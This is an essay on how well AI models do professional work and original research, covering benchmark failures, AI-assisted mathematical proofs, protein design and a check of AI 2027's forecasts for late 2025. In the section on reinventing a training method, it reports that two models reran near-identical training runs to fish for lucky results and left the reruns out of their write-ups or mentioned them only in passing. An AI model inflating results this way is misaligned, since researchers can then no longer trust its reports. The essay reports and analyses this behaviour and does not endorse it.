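Other failures in the study by Finley and colleagues look similar, though the evidence is less direct. When asked whether a furniture retailer should open a new store, Grok 4.6 based a careful analysis on forecasts that added customers' returns to sales instead of subtracting them. Subtracting returns is first-year accounting, and the model surely has that knowledge. With returns subtracted, the loan it recommended would break the retailer's agreement with its lenders. GPT-5.6 Sol found two small pricing errors in the fund's reports but missed the $25.7 million one.

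It is harder to tell why Grok 4.6 recommended surgery on a wound whose description suggested pyoderma gangrenosum, a rare skin disease that surgery can make worse. The model may have had too little knowledge of the disease, or it may simply have accepted the plan in the request. Asking it about the symptoms alone would help settle this, but the study doesn't report such a check.

Auditors who reviewed agents' work for *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) found several bad habits. Agents looked only at the most obvious document and concluded that the information didn't exist, when it was in another file. They checked amounts against the client's own report rather than a bank statement. When the evidence for a procedure was missing, they filled in the form with whatever they had instead of leaving the item open. This last habit resembles guessing on a factual question, and exam scoring may encourage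 both.

The evidence that models lose track over long tasks is weaker. In GDPval, models did best against professionals on tasks of up to two hours, and did worse as tasks got longer. The auditors also saw agents add numbers to one part of a document without considering what else had to change. But longer tasks usually require knowing and noticing more, so length alone may not be the problem.

Presentation was a weakness in 2025, but easy to improve. Formatting errors were the main reason GPT-5 lost in GDPval. When the researchers told it to convert its documents to images and look at them before finishing, the share of attempts in which it inspected its work rose from 15% to 97%, and its win rate rose by 5 points. Good presentation can also hide bad work. Surge AI describes models that missed visible hail damage in photographs and then presented their wrong conclusions in a tidy table.

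Models do lack some knowledge, especially knowledge that belongs to one organisation. Harvey's *Legal Agent Bench law firm knowledge* reports that on every task, agents try to work out from scratch which earlier cases and contract terms a firm would rely on. The information is in the firm's files, but an agent doesn't become familiar with them over several years as an employee would.

None of these studies counts how many failures come from missing knowledge and how many come from not using knowledge the model has. Companies also choose which failures to publish, and a model that overlooks an obvious danger is more newsworthy than one that has never heard of a disease. Still, the published cases mostly involve facts that a leading model would probably get right in an exam, so I expect most failures in finance, accounting and common medical problems to come from not using what the model knows.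 The proportions could be different in fields with little text.

### How far to trust the scores

Language models do most of the judging, and it isn't always clear how well they do it. Liu and colleagues compared their judge's preferences with those of experts and found that the two agreed more often than they disagreed, by 52 percentage points. If there were no ties, the judge contradicted the experts 24% of the time. Finley and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge and report no comparison with human graders, so the judge may have favoured the other Claude model that came first. But favouritism is harder when each item is a yes-or-no question about a specific fact, and in Xpertbench the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave its own work the lowest score in the table.

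Simple scoring programs can make mistakes too. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a tax question with the answer $259,487. A model answered $259,487.13, but the program deleted the decimal point, read the answer as $25,948,713, and marked it wrong. In another test, a program accepted a schedule with two-hour gaps when the limit was one hour.

Rubrics also turn a few experts' opinions into requirements. In the fund task, an agent that finds the suspicious price and recommends holding the reports until somebody confirms the currency fails one item, because the rubric requires a hold until the price is corrected. A reasonable manager might accept either. Language models drafted the rubrics in Xpertbench, and experts revised them. In the paper's appendix, a task about a dialogue between Confucius and Socrates appears with a rubric for a lesson on digital clocks. This is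 probably a mistake in preparing the paper, but it got through several rounds of review.

Many of these tests come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Surge AI sells training data to AI developers, and ByteDance's platform for experts offers both training data and evaluation. A test on which every model fails at tax helps sell tax data. ByteDance also makes Doubao, which came third on ByteDance's test. OpenAI has the opposite incentive with GDPval, since it sells the models. Finley and colleagues have at least published all the healthcare tasks and 50 of the finance tasks with their rubrics, so outsiders can check whether the requirements are fair.

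The most important missing number is professionals' score under the same rules. Tax advisers might do badly on a list of 50 items they have never seen, just as the virologists did when they had to pick out every true statement. By Finley and colleagues' estimates, one human attempt at every healthcare and finance task would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. That would be expensive but feasible for a company of Surge AI's size. Whoever designs a fair comparison would also have to decide whether the professionals may search the web or ask a colleague what the request means, because the agents could do neither.

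Accounting Today's *AI can't do accounting benchmarks are asking the wrong question* objects that several tests grade a model alone, whereas firms use it with other software and checks. In one of its examples, the best model calculated an American tax return correctly only about a third of the time, but it didn't have the tax software that any firm would use. The objection is good where the errors are in arithmetic, but it doesn't apply to the fund's reports, because accounting software would still multiply the number of shares by the wrong price.

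## Can models that have read the literature do original research?

In these professional tests, an expert could usually have described a good answer to the models in advance. Researchers work without that guidance, and they often have to find the question too.

Research has roughly five steps: choosing a question, forming an idea, testing it, judging the result and persuading other people. The work on the shortest-path algorithm that beats Dijkstra's included all five. Its inventors first had to suspect that a speed limit most computer scientists accepted did not apply. They then thought of finding the distances without ranking the destinations, and tested the idea with a proof. Finally, they had to judge whether the gain was large enough to matter and write a paper that other specialists would believe.

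Reading teaches some of these steps much better than others. Papers contain open problems, descriptions of methods and examples of finished arguments, so a well-read model has plenty to draw on for questions, ideas and write-ups. But no paper contains the result of a new experiment, so somebody has to run the experiment or, in mathematics, check the proof. Papers also contain little about judgment, because researchers rarely write up the projects they abandoned early.

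A reader commenting on the newsletter Understanding AI argues that a seasoned expert's hunch deserves trust because the expert has suffered the consequences of earlier wrong ones. Reinforcement learning similarly penalizes a model's mistakes, but only on tasks that developers can score.

We would therefore expect models to have reasonable ideas but poor judgment. That is roughly what researchers have found when models work alone in AI research. Models have done far better in mathematics.

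### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers thin out in a regular way. There are 50,847,534 of them below a billion, and a formula called the logarithmic integral overshoots that count by only about 1,700. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the error stays small, at most a constant times √*x* × ln *x* when counting primes up to any number *x*.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge chose to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting, and found the right counterpart to that setting in number theory. After that, he said, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

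One of Claude's contributions concerns a known proof of a simpler version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. That proof uses functions that equal zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate the repetition with a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude proposed using √*X* lifts for a sum over numbers up to *X*. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

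Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, and nobody else has described the collaboration in such detail. But in this account, the human played a large part. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that describes months of repeated, expert-guided work. In the same report, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people, if any, know all of that well enough to use it readily, so the model's wide reading was probably an advantage here.

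Alpöge published no ordinary paper, because written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. He instead released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean.
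- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several separately written programs checked the logic of the whole proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of these programs checked the full proof in under 28 minutes. By coincidence, the mathematician Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without Lean, appeared on the same day. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, and Masullo regards it as far from ready. The Lean proof is more than 250 times as long as Masullo's draft, but it was settled sooner because machines could check it.

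Lean has also changed what it takes to persuade people. Mathematicians accepted the result before anyone had explained it, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres also cites, expects distilling the ideas to take years. Alpöge suspects others will greatly simplify the argument.

### Who did what in other proofs

Human contributions to recent AI-assisted proofs range from months of guidance to a single prompt. In October 2026 OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of which came from one prompt each, according to Torres. At least some new mathematics therefore needs very little human guidance.

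Recent results on prime gaps give a rough idea of how large an AI contribution can be. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that to 240. GPT-6 Astra then helped OpenAI lower it to 186, though it is unclear how much of the work the model did. The company also reports that Astra improved a term in a bound on unusually large gaps that had stood for over 80 years.

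In December 2026 Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which concerns number systems where a number can factorise in more than one way. If we allow √−5 as a number, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). The class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails, and the conjecture predicts how often each kind of class group occurs. It predicts that about 44% of the number systems in one family have a class group whose size is divisible by 3. A team of AI agents built on an internal version of Gemini 4 produced the proof, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano. A computer checked the main theorems, according to *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*, from the news site Radar Digital.

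Dividing the credit is harder when a result builds directly on other people's work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Its agents took 88 hours, but that was only the last part of a much longer effort. In *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, Awan (2026) points to the human research that came first and asks what should count as an AI discovery. The announcement set off a public dispute over credit (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). Two months later, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

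The Riemann hypothesis is the best reply to the suspicion that AI companies publish the problems that happened to suit their models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that for three decades people had named it in advance as the result to watch for. As recently as a week before the result, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035.

### Proteins that bind

OpenAI's protein work is the clearest success outside mathematics. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes how the company's general-purpose models used reasoning and code to design new proteins, a job usually done by specialised biology models. Each protein was meant to bind, or stick, to a chosen target molecule. Laboratory tests of proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News'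 *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*.

The general-purpose model worked with specialised models, which helped supply the sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, and choose which candidates to test. Laboratory tests then showed which ones worked.

A success rate of 11% would be terrible for a tax adviser, but it is usable here because the laboratory can test many designs and discard those that fail. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, then 20 of them give a 1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 90% chance of at least one that binds. Some targets are surely harder than others, so the number needed will vary. Binding is only an early requirement for a drug. It takes years to find out whether a molecule is safe and helps patients, and no model can get that answer from the literature.

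### Ideas that look good on paper

In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether models have good research ideas. They asked more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write project ideas or to review ideas without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts'.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out the ideas, randomly assigning each researcher one from either an expert or the model. Each spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones. The model's ideas lost their earlier lead, and on many measures the human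 ideas scored higher.

The study used a 2024 model and covered a single field, so it doesn't measure what current models can do. Its finding about reviewers is more likely to last. Experts who read a proposal apparently can't see many of the faults that appear when somebody tries it. Human experts had the same difficulty in the earlier test by Wen and colleagues, where they did no better than chance at picking the more successful of two ideas. If specialists can't tell good ideas from bad ones by reading them, a model that learns mostly by reading will probably struggle too.

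### Two unpublished questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the later steps using the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public, so no model could have read the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tabular data has drifted from its training data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPUs for experiments and full internet access. The original authors then reviewed the resulting papers as they would a submission to a leading conference.

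They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' performance varied a great deal between the five steps.

| Step | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Nothing: the authors supplied it |
| Forming ideas | Proposed hypotheses similar to the authors' own first attempts |
| Testing | Ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault, but used small, artificial or hand-picked data |
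| Judging | Dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours |
| Persuading | Wrote dense papers that exceeded the page limit |

The agents' judgment was worst when something failed. The agent studying personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways to detect drifting data, found that none worked, and argued that no signal of drift existed. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

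The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers. Their own reviewing program raised many of the same objections as the human experts and never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

Before the experiment, nearly all of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. They were too pessimistic about the agents' engineering. On average, they also gave the agents about a 30% chance of writing a paper good enough for a weak acceptance.

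Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had no way to report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed one of them towards its weak negative result. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. A second run with GPT-5.6 Sol in its own software failed in similar ways, so an unsuitable set-up probably doesn't explain the failures. The study doesn't show how models released since then would do.

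Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. Kirgis and colleagues mention one that scored above the acceptance threshold for a 2025 workshop and another that a major language-processing conference accepted. They don't think this proves much, because reviewers are inconsistent and developers can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. If ten worthless papers each had an independent 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one would be accepted is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

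### Reinventing a training method

Kirgis and colleagues relied on human judgment to score the work, while Epoch AI used a numerical measure. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a new post-training technique. The test compared their techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper on that method, and each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

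GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. After Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and excluded the parts of the gain that fell outside the task's scope, 15% was left, and even that seems to come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Kirgis and colleagues mention that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so its result may understate what the underlying model can do.

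Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out. Neither properly acknowledged the existing work behind its method. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did report their negative results honestly, so agents don't always inflate their claims. But a researcher who has to recheck everything an agent reports saves much less time.

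GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper in training, and Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the full text, but none of them matched the original score. Fable 5.1 began to implement the method but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. Reading the paper was not enough here, evidently because a published method leaves a lot for the reader to get right.

Agents do better when they can improve an existing system step by step. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect in which agents beat the human speed record for training a small language model. But when Prime Intellect ran agents without internet access on a scored research task, none produced a fundamentally new method. The winning techniques all resembled published ones. Such work is still useful, since much human research also recombines known techniques.

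### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Most research consists of smaller tasks than inventing a method. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents, working unaided, completed 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

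These figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, which are probably not typical of their work. As people learn what the agents can do, they may delegate harder tasks, which would hide some of the progress, or stop delegating hopeless ones, which would exaggerate it. A project is also a chain of such tasks, and if it needed five in a row, each with a 46% chance of success, an agent working alone would finish the project about 2% of the time (0.46⁵). If a person caught each failure, the same agent could still save a lot of work.

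OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the research organisation logs 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour. This figure doesn't measure how much the agents discover. The article also reports that tasks which are hard to automate take up a growing share of researchers' time and could hold back the rest of the work.

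AI companies have made larger claims. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model called Luna, saving researchers several weeks. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in work with Claude. That percentage can mislead because it counts every decision equally, and choosing the question may matter more than the next hundred decisions. Luna's training used established techniques, so Sol's help is better evidence that models can do engineering than that they can invent something new.

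### Does cheap checking explain the pattern?

The usual explanation for these results is that AI advances fastest where answers are easy to check. Developers can then train models on millions of scored attempts, and users can run a model many times and keep only what works.

A little arithmetic shows why the reliability of the check matters as much as its price. Suppose that a share *p* of a model's attempts are good. The check passes every good attempt, but also passes a fraction *f* of the bad ones. Among the attempts that pass, the share that are really good is

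*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

When Lean checks a proof, *f*, the share of wrong attempts that pass, is practically zero. Even if only one attempt in a thousand is right, everything that passes is right. If *f* were 5%, only about 2% of the attempts that pass would be right. Trying an approach that is unlikely to succeed is therefore worthwhile only when the check almost never passes a wrong attempt.

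| Work | How to check it | Can a bad result pass? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof in Lean | Run a program, which took one checker under half an hour | Practically never | Riemann hypothesis proved |
| A protein that binds | Test it in a laboratory | Sometimes | About 11% of designs bound |
| A new training method | Train models and compare scores | Yes, especially after many reruns | At best 15% of the human gain |
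| An open-ended research paper | Have experts study it for days | Often, in ordinary peer review | Two rejections |

The protein results fit this explanation reasonably well. A laboratory test is slower and more expensive than running Lean, but it gives a fairly clear answer, and the specialised models cut the cost of testing by weeding out candidates beforehand. The results are a weak test of the explanation, though, since almost any theory would put protein binding somewhere between a proof and a clinical trial.

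AI research is a harder case. The models did badly on Epoch AI's task even though a computer could calculate their score. One reason is that each attempt takes a lot of computing time, so 3,000 GPU-hours allow far fewer attempts than a mathematical search does. Another reason is noise. If a useless method has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement in one training run, and an agent repeats the run ten times and reports the best result, that chance rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. When 10% of methods are really good, the share of good ones among the apparent successes then falls from 69% to 22%. The score was therefore easy to compute but a poor check on an agent optimizing for it.

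That account keeps the explanation but narrows it to checks that are easy to run, reliable and hard to game. It predicts that agents will do worse when they have to devise the check themselves, and the FrontierML benchmark from Synthetic Sciences gives this some support. The benchmark set 25 research challenges and gave agents 12 hours with powerful processors to design their own experiments and measures of success. All five models fell below the target, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on tasks with checkable answers, the best public models can now complete jobs that take skilled people up to 27 hours. But it also reports progress on tasks that are hard to score, so weak checks slow models down without stopping them.

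OpenAI's internal figures fit less well. Code that serves models is easy to test, at least in principle, because you can run it and measure its speed and output. Yet agents succeeded at tasks involving such code far less often than at monitoring training runs. Some tasks are harder than others even when their results are easy to check.

Human guidance is an alternative explanation. Alpöge steered Claude for months and Pagano guided DeepMind's agents, while the agents in the two failed AI-research studies worked alone. Those agents might also have done well if an expert had told them when to start over. Most of OpenAI's 377 results took one prompt, which suggests that guidance isn't the whole explanation. But nobody has published how many problems OpenAI tried without success, or whether the 377 results are as deep as a good conference paper. Some of the successes also came from newer models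 than the failures did, and the successes probably had much larger budgets. A fair test would give the same model and the same expert a problem of each kind.

Which of these explanations is right affects what happens next. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Epoch AI's results suggest that the claim about AI isn't true yet, because a training score is much less definite than a proof, though better checks could change that.

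Reinforcement learning needs scores, and one way to get them is to translate old work into a form that can be checked. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in 2026 Claude translated the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, which mathematicians had expected to take years. Another way is to train models to judge research reliably. The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues correctly rejected the agents' two papers. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well, and it is still unclear whether these reviewers can recognise good work.

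### The effect on published science

We can't judge how much AI has changed ordinary science from a handful of famous results. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, examined about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. They checked whether trends in the papers' vocabulary, structure, range of topics, references and authorship shifted after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

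Most trends continued. Of 14,484 common words, 796 became significantly more frequent after 2022 and 199 less frequent. "Delve" was nearly absent before 2023, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025. Papers did not use fewer scientific terms, though one might expect them to if models were adding padding.

The study also weakens the worry that everyone who uses the same models will study the same things. Papers in computer science have grown more alike, but that trend began well before 2022. Similarity among papers in health and life sciences seemed to jump after 2022, but the jump largely disappeared when the researchers removed 105 standard phrases, such as those about licences and authors' contributions.

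Bekkerman and colleagues did find that teams of computer scientists in Asia grew faster, and that the number of references per paper in health and life sciences rose faster, than before. They suggest that biomedical researchers had started using models to search the literature, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

This is good evidence that language models had not visibly reshaped how scientists write in these five fields by the end of 2025, but much weaker evidence about discovery. A paper with a major new idea can have the same headings, vocabulary and number of tables as a paper without one. The researchers also compared years rather than comparing people who used models with people who didn't, so a large effect on a few groups could disappear in the average. With only three years of data after 2022, a gradual change would be hard to distinguish from the existing trend.

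The study provides even less evidence about the models of 2026. Research takes months or years to be published, so many of the papers from 2025 describe work done with the models of 2023 and 2024, or with none. Every discovery in this section came later. Even a repeat of the study might miss the Riemann proof, since Alpöge released it as code without a paper.

### What the models had besides text

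None of these successes shows what a model can do from text alone. OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Claude had Alpöge's direction in the Riemann proof and built on Mathlib, which people had spent years writing. The protein designs depended on specialised biology models and a laboratory.

Text still contributed a great deal. To write a proof that uses 50 years of number theory, a system must have learned that work, and Pachocki's figures link OpenAI's first groundbreaking results in mathematics to better pretraining. But learning a literature is different from extending it. The agents that couldn't reproduce a training method had the paper describing it.

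Researchers could measure the contribution of text more directly by testing one model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same tools and guidance, on the same open problems. The comparison would not be perfectly clean, because the version with only pretraining would need some help to follow instructions. No company has published such a comparison for a model capable of the proofs of 2026.

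## Was AI 2027 right about late 2025?

*AI 2027*, published on April 3, 2025, predicted a model with "PhD-level knowledge of every field" at the end of that year. We have to judge this forecast by the models that existed at that time. Nearly all the discoveries in the previous section date from 2026, too late to support it.

The scenario describes how AI might develop up to the end of 2027, a few months at a time, and has two endings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text in a livelier style. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the forecasting initiative at RAND, a research organisation. Kokotajlo had published a similar scenario in August 2021. *Introducing AI 2027* describes that earlier scenario as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the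 years that followed. For AI 2027, the team also used about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people.

*AI 2027* treated 2027 as the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, not as a firm date, and its authors' medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. Readers commenting on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, explained why a scenario that picks the likeliest next event each time tends to predict events too early. Suppose a step has a 50% chance of taking two months, a 20% chance of taking one and a 30% chance of taking eight. The scenario would allow two months, but the average is 3.6, so five such steps would take 10 months in the scenario and 18 on average. Lifland replied that he and his co-authors hadn't worked quite so mechanically and had also tried to keep the whole story plausible.

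Most of this uncertainty concerns 2027. AI 2027 describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as substantially more grounded, because that part mainly extrapolates trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. It is therefore reasonable to judge its predictions for late 2025 fairly strictly.

### Agent-1

In the scenario's late 2025, a fictional company called OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1, a model for internal use that it doesn't release until early 2026. Agent-1 is good at many things but best at helping with AI research. AI 2027 warns that Agent-1 could also give terrorists a lot of help in making biological weapons, because of its "PhD-level knowledge of every field" and its access to the web. OpenBrain promises the government that the model will refuse such requests. AI 2027 mentions PhD-level knowledge to support this warning about misuse, and doesn't define the phrase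 or attach a number to it.

Other passages suggest what they had in mind. Agent-1 "knows more facts than any human" and solves well-specified coding problems extremely quickly, but it is bad at even simple long tasks, such as beating a video game it hasn't played before. AI 2027 compares it to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. "Research taste", the sense of what to study next and which experiments to run, becomes a notable strength only with Agent-2 in January 2027, and even Agent-2 only matches an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile in this respect.

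So AI 2027 meant that Agent-1 would know a great deal, and probably that it would pass expert exams. The paper predicted that Agent-1 would do professional work only in small, supervised pieces, and did not claim that Agent-1 could do original research.

*AI 2027* was more precise about Agent-1's other abilities. Its footnotes predicted how Agent-1 would score on three benchmarks when it was released in early 2026. The results for the end of 2025 come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

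| Benchmark | Forecast for Agent-1 | Best result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 80% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 85% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering, where 1 is a human expert baseline) | 1.3 | 1.13 |

Real models were a little below all three forecasts, with a few months still to go. The RE-Bench result is the roughest, since it covers only five of the seven tasks and the testers hadn't tried some of the strongest models. Still, anyone can compare the forecasts with the results. GPQA Diamond already existed in April 2025, so AI 2027 could have included a numerical forecast for scientific knowledge too.

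### The authors' own grading

In February 2026, Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded the scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. It estimated that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. At 65% of the predicted pace, the changes the scenario placed in the nine months from April to December 2025 would take nearly 14 months, until about the end of May 2026.

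The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Averaging by category gives 58 to 66%, but averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule. The authors preferred the lower figures because they care more about what models can do than about how much computing power goes into them. Accuracy also varied widely between predictions. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

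A shortfall in training computation probably limited the knowledge of real models. The scenario gives Agent-1 4 × 10²⁷ operations of training computation, 200 times as many as GPT-4. AI Futures Project estimates, with very wide uncertainty, that by the end of 2025 no leading company had carried out a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, which came out that February. Among the open models that researchers have tested, larger ones hold more rare facts. If the estimate is right, the real models of December 2025 were less likely than Agent-1 to have learned the obscure parts of every field.

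The graders quoted the passage about bioweapons in full and then commented on the two dangers it describes, hacking and bioweapons. They thought AI was very strong at helping people hack, but were unsure how well models could hack alone. They also judged bioweapon capabilities on track, because OpenAI had raised its biological risk level to "High" and Anthropic had moved to "ASL-3". They gave no separate verdict on whether any model had PhD-level knowledge of every field.

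### What "High" and ASL-3 measure

Under the 2023 rules that Epoch AI quotes, a model reaches OpenAI's High capability level for biological and similar weapons if it can either help an expert develop a novel threat or give meaningfully better assistance to "anyone with basic training in a relevant field", such as someone who has taken an introductory undergraduate biology course. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met the second condition but knows of no model that had met the first.

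ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's set of stricter safeguards against theft and misuse. The company requires them for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain such weapons. Anthropic first applied them to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model was that capable, but could no longer rule it out. OpenAI likewise described its first High designation, for ChatGPT agent that July, as a precaution.

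These designations are weak evidence about knowledge of every field, most obviously because they cover only a small part of science. AI companies test models' knowledge of biology intensively because mistakes there could be catastrophic, but they have no similar reason to test knowledge of medieval Portuguese law. Biology also has an enormous published literature, so we expect models to know it better than many other subjects.

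Even within biology, the threshold is too low to establish expert-level knowledge. A model can know less than a specialist and still be very useful to someone who has taken one biology course. And when a company applies safeguards because it can't rule out a danger, its decision reflects its own uncertainty as much as the model's ability.

The grading also infers the scenario's premise from its conclusion. AI 2027 argued that Agent-1 could help terrorists because it had PhD-level knowledge and could browse the web. A real model could provide the same help by finding good sources and explaining them patiently, so evidence of the help doesn't show that the model has PhD-level knowledge.

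The evidence about biological knowledge is more direct. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on written troubleshooting questions. A report by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, draws on discussions with 21 experts in late 2025 and describes language models' performance in biological domains as expert-level. However, the randomised trial with novices in a laboratory found no clear benefit from the models of mid-2025. So the claim looks right for written work in biology, but this is little evidence about the other fields.

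### Outside assessments

*Checking in on AI-2027*, published six months after the scenario, checked the claims that seemed testable. It concluded that the predictions for August 2025 had come true in September. The scenario had predicted scores of 65% on OSWorld and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% and 82% on September 29.

Commenters disputed this. One pointed out that a delay of a month or more is large for a forecast made only four or five months ahead. Another objected that the 82% came from running the model many times on each problem and selecting an answer, and that the OSWorld result came from a revised version of the test. Even if the 82% counts, SWE-bench scores had risen by about 2 points a month instead of the predicted 3. The authors' later grading partly supports these critics, because it used a much lower SWE-bench score for mid-2025 than the check-in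 did. Commenters also objected that the 2025 predictions hadn't been especially bold, so even a sceptic of the whole scenario might have made similar ones.

An independent online tracker follows 53 of the scenario's predictions. In April 2026 its maker rated 14 confirmed, 3 ahead of schedule, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 "emerging" and 9 not yet testable. The first three groups make up 27 of the 53 predictions (51%), or 27 of 31 (87%) if we leave out the emerging and untestable ones, so the percentage depends mostly on how one treats the unsettled cases. The maker also noticed that predictions about risks tended to come true early and those about capabilities late.

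*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares many forecasts from the previous 18 months and ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate. Most of the others predicted slower progress than occurred. For example, Todd had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had already reached 40% a year earlier. Even *AI 2027* underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It predicted $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

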